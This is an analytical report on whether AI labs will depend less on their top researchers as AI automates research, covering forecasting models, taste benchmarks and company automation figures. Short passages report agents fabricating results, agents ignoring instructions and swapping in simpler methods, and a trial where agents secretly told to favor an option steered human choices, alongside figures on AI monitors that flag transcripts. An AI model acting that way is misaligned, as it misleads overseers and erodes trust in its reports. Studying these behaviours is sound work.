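In December 2025, some of the people behind AI 2027 presented the AI Futures Model, which they built to forecast when AI systems will automate AI research and how fast those systems will improve afterwards. The model multiplies a company's research taste by its experiment throughput, which depends on its coding labor and experiment compute. Better taste can therefore speed up research even if the company runs no more experiments.

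In this model, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so the experiments she selects are 3.7 times as valuable. An AI system replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own. The company's taste is the average across all its researchers, including the AI systems. This average improves slowly while AI replaces only the researchers with the worst taste, and faster once AI chooses most of the experiments and keeps getting better.

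When a company's taste is the average of its researchers' taste, almost no individual matters much. If a company has 1,000 researchers whose taste varies as the model assumes, replacing the best one with an average colleague lowers the company's taste by only about 0.24%. Once AI systems reach the 99th percentile, replacing her with one of them lowers it by about 0.04%. On these assumptions, the company's percentage dependence on its best researcher falls throughout the transition.

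The model takes a simple average of researchers' taste, so the top 0.3% would account for only about 1% of the company's total even with a taste of 3.7 each. A reader objected that these researchers probably contribute more, because they set research directions for other people. One of the developers replied that they had intended to replace the average but hadn't had time. The developer thought a more faithful version would be complicated because it would have to track how much experiment compute each person and AI system controls. The model also leaves out how human and AI taste might complement each other.

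How much one departure matters depends heavily on how the researchers' taste is averaged. At the opposite extreme from averaging, one person's taste would determine the value of every experiment in the company. If that person were the best of 1,000 researchers and someone at the 99.8th percentile took over, the company's taste would fall by about 9%. If the best available successor were at the 99th percentile, it would fall by about 28%. These losses are at least dozens of times larger than 0.24%, although the researchers are equally talented in each case.

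Most companies are presumably somewhere between these extremes. A senior researcher may decide that a hundred people will work on reinforcement learning, but those people still choose many of their own experiments, and her colleagues can correct her if she makes a bad choice. The program's dependence on her comes partly from her talent and partly from how much authority it has given her.

AI systems would also limit the damage. Once they reach the 99th percentile, the company never has to accept a successor below that level, so it can't lose more than 28%. The loss shrinks further as the systems' taste approaches hers, and disappears when they match it. Until then, faster execution increases the damage from each percentage point of lost taste.

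These figures all depend on how much better the best researchers are. The developers defended the shape of their distribution by citing a survey with 12 responses, which they advised people not to take too seriously.

### Taste that goes out of date

Neither Fourie's model nor the AI Futures Model covers how a human successor acquires a predecessor's judgment. Oliver Sourbut, who has written about the role of exploration in AI research, thinks of taste as a stock that people build up by observing experiments, their own or other people's. The stock shrinks as people forget and as the field moves on to problems where their old intuitions don't work. In a field that changes as quickly as AI, taste could go out of date very fast.

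On this account, a successor needs experience with the right experiments as well as talent. Some good research habits are useful in any field, such as being open to surprises and planning experiments to learn as much as possible. But knowing which experiments will be informative mostly takes field-specific knowledge, which people usually gain by doing the research. A deputy who has watched the program's experiments for two years may therefore be a better replacement than a more brilliant outsider. Companies could prepare for a departure by letting more people see and discuss results, including failures.

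In its simplest form, the idea fits in one equation:

monthly change in taste = learning from experiments − depreciation rate × current taste

Suppose that taste depreciates at a continuous rate of 10% a month and that a successor starts some way below the departed researcher. If both would eventually reach the same level, half of the gap closes in about seven months. If automation makes the program five times faster, people see five times as many experiments a month and old knowledge becomes obsolete five times as fast. The level that people eventually reach doesn't change, but half of the gap now closes in about 1.4 months. Replacement time has fallen fivefold and speed has risen fivefold, so the formula gives the same amount of progress forgone.

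However, that assumes people can learn from five times as many experiments. If they can absorb only as many as before, while their knowledge goes out of date five times faster, their taste eventually falls to a fifth of its former level. This would happen to both the key researcher and her successor. Losing her might then matter less, because nobody's intuitions would be keeping up.

AI systems might cope better with a fast-moving field, because instances can share what they observe and together see far more experiments than any person could. But today's systems learn inefficiently from experience, so seeing more experiments doesn't guarantee better taste. They also can't easily replace experience with extra thought. Sourbut expects sharply diminishing returns from reasoning longer about which experiment to run without new results. If this is right, a shortage of compute would slow both the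 research and the training of human or AI successors.

### How long dependence could stay high

Dependence rises and then falls if AI systems take over execution first and judgment later, but not otherwise. If they improved at both equally fast, the 10 hours and 90 hours in the Amdahl example would shrink together, and the departure would always lengthen the cycle by 10%. If they learned to set direction first, the program would depend less on senior people from the start and might need more engineers to carry out the AI systems' ideas.

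The period of high dependence could be short. In December 2025, one developer of the AI Futures Model gave median dates of 2030 for AI systems that could replace a company's entire coding staff and 2031 for systems with research taste as good as the best human researcher's. The gap suggests that a program might be most dependent on its best researchers for about a year, which is long enough to matter in a race between companies. Both dates were partly intuitive, and experiments that measure the taste of AI systems could change the second date substantially.

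The change would probably also be gradual. Coding ability and research taste may be two ends of one range of skills, from making small decisions to making large ones. AI systems might first choose the settings for a trial, later design whole experiments, and only much later decide which problems a company should work on. People would keep making the largest decisions for longest, and because fewer people make those, a program could come to depend less on most of its researchers but more on two or three.

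The peak may be low if, as Anthropic believes, most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart. A program that advances mainly this way needs competent judgment more often than brilliant judgment, and competent people are easier to replace. But a rare idea can still matter a great deal, and nobody can know in advance which researcher will have the next one.

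A program's dependence on its key researchers might also rise and never fall. Anthropic acknowledges that scaling up today's training methods may not produce whatever separates a great researcher from a competent one. In that case, AI systems would keep making research easier to carry out, and each of the few people with exceptional judgment would have more and more work waiting for their decisions.

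If AI systems do acquire that judgment, they will also limit how long any departure can slow a program. If a researcher leaves three months before an AI system can match her, the program's research slows for at most three months, even if a human successor would have needed six. Late in the transition, a program could have little reason to search for a replacement even if her absence slowed its research by a third.

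## Experiments comparing the research judgment of AI systems and experts

The AI Futures Model's figures for research taste come mostly from expert judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of research taste by giving AI models and human experts the same research problems. The test covers only experimental taste, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems.

### Separating judgment from coding

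When an AI agent gets a good research result, it can be hard to tell whether it chose good experiments or just wrote good code. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore split the work between two roles. The researcher, who is either a person or the model under test, describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. It is not told whether the researcher is a person or a model. AI monitors reject any description so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions itself, and any report in which it offers research advice.

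There are eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they didn't use. In that task, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens, or fragments of text, from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on them predicts good-quality text as accurately as possible. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and last up to 120 hours altogether. The researcher saw a score on practice data whenever an experiment produced a solution, but the final score came from hidden data.

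The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each had between 4 and 16 paid hours to read about the relevant field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt became the human standard. The models' results are averages of six attempts at each task, so the comparison is between a typical attempt by a model and the best of about three attempts by people.

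### Opus 5.5 and the best experts

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how many hours of computing a model and the best expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert passed after 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The overall figure is the geometric mean across tasks, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 1 on another give an overall figure of 2.

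A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip. Doubling the number of chips might not halve the time, because a researcher has to see the results of one experiment before designing the next.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final results regardless of the time taken, on a scale where a deliberately simple solution scores 0 and the best expert's solution scores 1. The table shows both measures for some of the 20 models.

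| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31 to 1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
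| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, is the only model in the table whose whole interval is above 1. Its multiplier of 2.3 is equivalent to doing in about 17 hours what took the best expert 40 hours. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert, and most of the difference was the expert's salary. A company could pay for about 32 attempts by Opus 5.5 for the price of one by an expert.

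Its final results were only 14% better than the experts', though. Late in an attempt, a small improvement can take many hours, so a slightly better researcher can save a lot of time. Replacing experts would therefore greatly benefit a program that spends most of its time waiting for experiments, but would help much less if the program only needs the best possible final answer.

The figure of 2.3 is also quite uncertain. A model's multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks, and there were only eight tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to do. The comparison with people is also indirect. Once a model passes the expert's best score, the basic measure counts only how quickly it got there and ignores further progress, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Opus 5.0 and then converted the results into human terms. They are more confident in the trend across models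 than in any one model's figure.

Splitting the work between researcher and coder also seems unlikely to have lowered the models' scores. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 when it directed the coding agent and 0.80 when it did everything itself, a difference well within the margin of error.

### How models and experts worked

The experts still had better habits in some respects. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied by chance between runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment and seldom gave up on an idea partway through, while people usually changed one thing at a time. A program that relied on such a model would need somebody to check whether its discoveries were real, especially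 before committing a large training run to them.

Opus 5.0's multiplier rose with more thinking, from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it write at least 200,000 tokens of thoughts and plans between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. On the six tasks in this comparison, this made it 1.38 times as efficient as it had been at maximum effort, at 53% extra cost, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no improvement. Oliver Sourbut may therefore be right to expect sharply diminishing returns from thinking without new results, but they seem to start only after a good deal of thinking.

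Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main test, given the earlier results from the same attempts. The best predictions were about halfway in accuracy between a guess that nothing would change and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of that gap by about October 2030. Their predictions are improving more slowly than the compute multiplier, so models are presumably getting better at experiments in other ways.

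Neither the models nor the experts produced a solution with a new structural component. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final solutions by originality. Some followed a known recipe with adjusted settings, some combined known methods, and some made structural changes to a known method. About 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts also contained no new structural components. Of the experts' solutions, 20% were adjusted recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% contained structural changes.

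Neither the models nor the experts invented anything in TasteVal, so it can't show whether people are better than models at having new ideas. A budget of forty hours on one chip may favor known methods. TasteVal is therefore little help in judging whether AI could replace someone whose value lies in rare inventions.

### How quickly the models are improving

Between 2023 and December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). It would grow 1.8-fold in a year at the old rate and 16-fold at the new one, with an interval of about 5-fold to more than 100-fold. The quality of the models' final results has doubled at a steady rate of once every 14.6 months since 2023.

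Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into the AI Futures Model, using parameters chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers. Those parameters had assumed that taste doubles about every 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general AI capability, whereas the TasteVal trend since December is one doubling every 4.6 points. With the faster rate, the chance that better taste alone could make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

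Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It holds only if the recent trend continues and applies to experiments far larger than those on a single chip, and if skills they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. Kokotajlo and two of the model's other developers helped design the test, so the test isn't fully independent of the forecast.

The assumption about choosing problems matters most for a program's dependence on people. If it is wrong, a program could still depend on the people who choose problems long after it stops depending on those who design experiments.

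### Repairing faults in AI models

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an even larger advantage over people in a different kind of research. It had Claude work on ten faults in the behavior of other AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each fault had a benchmark, so Claude could try a way of training the model, see the score and try again. Claude found fixes for all ten that didn't reduce the models' general abilities.

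On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If the original model had scored 60%, for example, Claude would have raised it to 94% and the researchers to 68%. Claude's methods also worked on benchmarks that Anthropic had withheld and on models more than four times as large, so they weren't just tricks for raising one score.

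Anthropic attributes Claude's 85% to repeated testing, and describes the human side of the comparison as ideas from experienced researchers. If the people had fewer chances to test and revise their ideas, some of the gap comes from the number of attempts rather than better judgment. That would matter little to a company that wanted a fault repaired, but a great deal to one deciding whether Claude could replace a senior researcher, because the most important decisions in a program allow few attempts.

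### Research without a scoring rule

Everyone in the main TasteVal experiment could see a reliable score. Researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measure of progress, which may turn out to be a bad one. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore rewrote four of the tasks to tell participants that a score existed but not how to calculate it, and removed the practice data and practice scores.

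Without the scoring rule, Opus 5.0's multiplier on these tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts still had the rule, so the lower figures probably understate how well the models would compare if neither side had it. Even so, the results suggest that supplying a good scoring rule can be worth about as much as doubling the speed of the chip. Someone who can turn a vague goal into a reliable score might therefore become one of the most valuable people in an automated program.

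Models, too, are learning to build their own tests. Both models did so in almost every attempt without the scoring rule. Opus 4.5 mostly used part of its training data, and its test scores often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain. But both models' multipliers fell by similar proportions, so there is no evidence yet that newer models cope better without the scoring rule.

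Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that most tests of AI research use problems that a computer can score. These include the work behind Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an earlier study of using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues instead gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

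Both authors clearly rejected the two papers. The paper on the personas that language models can adopt scored 2 out of 6, and the paper on detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data scored 1.

The agents succeeded at the engineering, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments without help. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered that question expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix, but this didn't happen. The agents' first hypotheses were also good, and resembled those the authors had started with.

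The problems began when early results were disappointing. In the study of data tables, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using small experiments and artificial data. With 110 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, called that conclusion "a huge leap". In the study of personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

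AI reviewers also criticized the agents' drafts for many of the same faults that the authors later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with a better experiment. They finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. AI systems therefore seem better at recognizing a bad paper than at knowing what to do about it. But since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

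Kirgis and colleagues repeated the study of data tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's own software for running agents. This agent had a different problem with its budget, which it used up in just over two days, but its experiments were again too small and it found nothing new. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers 800 attempts by eight AI systems at 100 research tasks. All eight had the same core failures, although some fabricated results much more often than others. A program probably couldn't avoid those failures just by switching to another company's model.

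Earlier agents had failed at coding as well as judgment. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents write a machine learning paper, using models from 2025. Three failed. When the work became difficult, the agents often replaced the planned method with a simpler one, or used outdated software despite instructions not to. They also made mistakes that an experienced researcher would probably have noticed at once. In one case they kept comparing other methods with the standard one even though it was performing 95% below its established level.

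The fourth attempt led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. People helped choose the idea and usually decided when to abandon a failed experiment.

The two studies used different models, software and questions, so they don't establish a trend. But the difference between their results is what we would expect if AI systems were learning execution before judgment. The agents running on 2025 models often couldn't build what they had planned, whereas the agent running on Opus 4.8 could build almost anything but pursued weak ideas very thoroughly.

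There are reasons to be cautious about the rejections. The authors knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly. The study also covered only two questions. Still, blind reviewers would probably also have rejected papers whose experiments were too small to support their claims.

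### Judging which research is worth doing

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a question, so even their study didn't test how well agents choose problems. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, came closer by testing whether models can recognize which of two research proposals experienced researchers prefer. All the proposals were about AI safety, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 of them in response to 45 research questions.

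Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before any discussion, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, another researcher agreed 53% of the time, where chance would have given 50%. Discussion alone didn't help, as agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only when the researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, which was true of fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

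For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experts would agree with the first researcher 77% of the time on these pairs. One person's preferences determined the correct answer for about 40% of the pairs.

The best model, Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. More thinking helped it, since it scored only 48% at low effort. The other models' results were too close to chance to be evidence of skill. Some of their mistakes came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the instructions said not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered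 the same question. Models may therefore have somewhat better judgment than their scores suggest.

Baig and colleagues analyzed the recorded discussions and attributed 23% of the experts' disagreements to different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Another 21% arose because researchers weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and 17% because someone had misread the proposal. Better writing could reduce misreading, but people may continue to disagree about what matters even when they understand each other.

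If ordinary experts disagree this much, a program's direction can depend heavily on who is in charge. Replacing one competent research lead with another could lead to a very different set of projects, though not necessarily a worse one, because agreement among experts doesn't show that they are right. A researcher with exceptional taste might often disagree with her colleagues, and a test like this one would lower her score for those disagreements.

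The proposals were also mostly unremarkable. A score of 5 meant that an experienced, full-time safety researcher might have written the proposal, and only about 2% of ratings were that high. TASTE therefore mainly tests whether a model can tell a weak idea from a decent one. Recognizing an idea that could change the field is probably harder, and a program is more likely to depend on a particular person for that.

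TastyBench uses citations to avoid relying on experts' opinions. It tested whether AI models could predict which of 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, published in early 2024, would gain citations fastest. The three leading models tested, including GPT-5.1, did about equally badly. No people took the same test, so the models may have done badly because the task is very hard. Citations also depend on fame, timing and how easily others can reuse the work.

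### Why the results seem to conflict

The same model can do well on one of these tests and poorly on another, so the age of the models can't explain the conflicting results. Opus 5.0 slightly outperformed the best experts on TasteVal, though the difference was within the margin of error, but it did no better than chance on TASTE.

A better explanation is that the tests provide different amounts of feedback. On TasteVal, Opus 5.0 proposed about 22 experiments per attempt and could learn from each before planning the next. Claude had a benchmark for every fault it repaired. On TASTE, a model had to judge a four-month project from a short description, with no way to try it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied were in between. They could run as many experiments as their budget allowed, but had no reliable way to tell whether they were getting closer to a good answer.

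TasteVal and TASTE also define a correct answer differently. On TasteVal, the better solution is the one that scores better, regardless of anyone's opinion. On TASTE, a model can lose points for disagreeing with one confident researcher, even if the project it preferred would have turned out well. A model that scored 60% on TASTE might therefore have worse judgment than the experts or just different judgment, and the only way to find out would be to carry out the projects.

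The results are consistent with AI systems that are very good at improving a known measure, much weaker at open research questions, and weakest at deciding what deserves attention. The larger the share of a program's research that has a clear measure, the more such systems would reduce its dependence on people. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much leading AI companies rely on open-ended research. A company that mostly adjusts training methods and checks whether benchmark scores rise may already be able to replace many of the people who design its experiments, but one looking for a new way to train models would still need them.

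Companies can also change which researchers they depend on by turning open problems into measurable ones, as Anthropic did with deception. This makes some researchers easier to replace but increases dependence on whoever chooses the measures.

### The missing comparison with the best researchers

None of these tests compared models with the few people whose departure would hurt an AI company most. The TasteVal experts had relevant experience, but Jaffe and Sherburn don't claim that these experts were leaders of their field. Some of the researchers who rated proposals for TASTE had worked on AI safety for only six months. Kirgis and colleagues used the standard of a good conference paper, which many researchers meet every year.

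In the AI Futures Model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the median taste, which gives a rough idea of how much better the very best might be. If the TasteVal experts were typical of the researchers in the model, the best of three would usually have about 1.4 times the median taste. The top researcher would then have about 2.6 times the taste of the best TasteVal expert. Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 is a little lower, and its interval of 1.15 to 4.37 extends far below and far above 2.6.

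This calculation is only suggestive. Little evidence supports the assumed spread of talent, and companies may already employ better researchers than the TasteVal experts. The calculation also accounts only for taste in working on a given problem, not for taste in choosing what to work on. A researcher who is only slightly better than her colleagues at designing experiments might still be the person whose loss would hurt the program most, because she chose a successful line of research two years before anyone else took it seriously.

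Testing that ability would mean asking senior researchers and AI systems to choose between real projects, then waiting to see which succeeded. That could take a year or more, and by then newer models would have replaced the ones tested. Few outsiders could run this test, since the projects would be secret and the researchers have little time to spare. An AI company could do it with little effort by recording what its research leads and its models each recommend before a project starts. It would also need to fund some of the projects that only the models favored, to learn whether its leads had been right to reject them.

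## What AI companies report about who directs their research

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about how much research their AI systems do than about whose project choices succeed. The most detailed measure is the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI with six levels, from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does all of it without humans.

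AL1 and AL2 cover lower levels of AI involvement. At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), agents do large parts of a task under close human direction, while people make the decisions and fit the parts together. At AL4 ("AI leads"), agents complete most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise them, correct their course and approve the results.

Mint reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI led or collaborated in more than 90% of the work, so people were still closely directing the agents in between 64% and 74% of it.

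The word "leads" is slightly misleading. If a researcher asks Claude whether sparse attention would make the next model cheaper, and Claude runs a trial and reports a conclusion, Claude has led the work, but the researcher chose the question. Headlines such as Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* can give the impression that Claude decides what a quarter of the company works on. The rise from 1% to 26% is good evidence that Anthropic needs fewer people to plan experiments in detail, which Owen found was mostly the job of junior staff. It is much weaker evidence that the company needs fewer of the senior people who choose the problems.

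A company-wide percentage can also hide large differences between lines of research. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, point out that AI might already lead every task in some lines. In a company with four equal lines, the index is 25% if AI leads a quarter of the tasks in each, and all four still need people every day. The index is also 25% if AI leads every task in one line and none in the others, but then the company could lose the head of that line with little harm and would depend on the other three heads as much as ever.

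Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Spoken decisions leave few written traces, so the index may also miss some of the human direction behind work that Claude appears to lead.

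### Code, agent workdays and waiting

Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude's share of the code Anthropic merges rose from over 80% in May to over 90% by November 2026. Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90% or more by June, but they also counted scripts and experimental code. Neither figure can rise much further, and both measure only execution.

Engineers at Anthropic are also producing more code. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its best model than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic suspects this is also too high. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had similar doubts about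 the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, criticizing its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

OpenAI measures its agents' effort, and Pistillo and colleagues report that its research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor in November 2026. If agents could do everything people can, and a workday of their effort were worth as much as a person's, a company with 100 researchers would have the labor of 670. Losing one average researcher would then reduce its labor by about 0.15%, compared with 1% without agents. But if agents can only carry out what people choose, each researcher directs almost six workdays of agent effort a day, and a bad choice wastes all of it. The ratio doesn't show how well agents can replace people, so it is compatible with either more or less dependence on key researchers.

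Measures of AI labor are also easy to inflate. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. That equals about 110,000 eight-hour workdays on one project.

Another Anthropic figure seems to bear more directly on human bottlenecks. Claude sessions at the company spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If people always answered immediately, a session would take about a fifth as long. Pistillo and colleagues treat this as an example of Amdahl's law, and argue that it gives companies a growing incentive to automate the steps that people still do.

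An idle session doesn't necessarily hold up research, though. If a researcher leaves a session open while he is at lunch, it may be delaying nothing important. By contrast, suppose another researcher runs five sessions, each of which works for one minute and then needs an answer that takes her a minute to write. If she answers them in turn, each session is idle 80% of the time, while she is busy throughout. Making Claude twice as fast wouldn't help her, but having a colleague take over two of the sessions would double the work done.

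Sessions wait for junior engineers as well as for research directors. The 80% may therefore reflect a general shortage of human attention, which a company can fix by hiring, and it is weak evidence about how much the company depends on particular people.

Better evidence for a shortage of judgment is that Anthropic's employees now generate far more ideas, initiatives and tools than the company can pursue. Somebody has to choose among them, as people who expect programs to depend more on their key researchers would predict. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it lacks people with good judgment, compute or staff time.

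Handing over execution to AI may also make researchers harder to replace, because their colleagues may know less about their work. One Anthropic employee said that asking each other for small favors, such as help with a script, used to create "a little mutual awareness", which is lost when people ask Claude instead. Another described days when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing. If researchers see less of each other's work, a deputy will be less prepared to take over. But a researcher who no longer follows her own project closely takes less tacit knowledge with her when she leaves.

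### Which functions people still hold

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research to agents until no human is involved. They divide the process into execution, review and decision-making, and divide decision-making into direction-setting and authorization. The table summarizes the position as of November 2026.

| Function | Who performs it | Public evidence |
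|---|---|---|
| Execution | Mostly AI agents, often under close human direction | AI leads or collaborates in over 90% of Anthropic's AI research |
| Review of agents' behavior | Mostly AI monitors | People at Anthropic check about 50 transcripts a week |
| Direction-setting | People choose the broad directions, while agents choose some of the experiments | Anthropic's accounts of its own projects |
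| Authorization | People, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees | Company safety policies |

Companies have automated much of the review of AI transcripts. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people look at about 50 of those. The flagged transcripts are one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. At OpenAI, monitors escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of the records of internal coding agents.

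However, these figures are about catching agents that misbehave. They don't show how often people check whether a research result is correct, which matters more for a program's dependence on its researchers. Anthropic reported in June that human code review had already become a bottleneck, so people were evidently still checking a good deal of the agents' work. The company's automated reviewer would have caught a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which suggests that AI can take over part of this job.

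Pistillo and colleagues sometimes read too much into the 26%. In their summary, they take it to mean that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions, including safety assessments and deployment. But people still supervise and approve the work that Claude "leads", and the same report later says that consequential decisions remain under human control. The 26% is better evidence of agents making small decisions while working toward a goal that somebody else has set.

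A program can easily reassign a person's authority, so its dependence on that person comes from the judgment they contribute. When agents prepare the options and recommend one, people may just agree. In an Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents were secretly told to favor one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The figure overstates the agents' influence if some people would have chosen that option anyway. If executives mostly approve what agents propose, losing an executive would harm the program less than one would expect from her title.

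Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as agents do more of its research, but it hasn't said which decisions. Such a rule would keep some people in authority even if their judgment were no better than Claude's.

### A project where people chose only the problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published what it calls the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. The project tested whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Results were measured on a scale from the weak supervisor's own performance up to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

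Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between a weak model's score and that of a fully trained strong model in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two people, so the comparison doesn't show that they had better ideas per hour. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

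People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. Anthropic says that direction-setting was "the only meaningful role a human played". It is using the term narrowly, since direction-setting usually includes deciding which experiments to run, and the agents did that themselves.

Once the project had started, Anthropic could have lost the people who set it up and still got the result. It would have needed them again to come up with the next problem and a way to score the answers. A program that works like this depends on its key researchers mainly between projects, and it needs them more often as its agents finish faster. How much it would lose without them depends on how scarce good problems are. Many people could probably have suggested the question about AI supervision, but turning it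 into a problem with a clear floor and ceiling took more skill.

### Comparing Claude's next steps with researchers'

Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions with those of its researchers. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took an unhelpful direction that they later corrected. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

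There were 129 such moments. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so this result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a model did better than the researchers in 64% of the weak moments and 20% of the strong ones, it would do better overall only if more than about 68% of their decisions were weak, and the actual share is presumably lower.

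Another problem is that the judge had information about how the researcher's step turned out, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. A suggestion that would also have failed might look better than a known mistake. On the strong moments, hindsight favors the researcher instead, so the 64% is probably too high and the 20% too low.

The improvement between models is more informative, since the choice of moments affects both models. With 129 moments, the margin of error on each percentage is about plus or minus 8 points, so the 13-point rise is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The rise is consistent with the rapid improvement in experimental taste that Jaffe and Sherburn measured with TasteVal. But the comparison covers small steps within investigations that somebody had already decided were worth the time.

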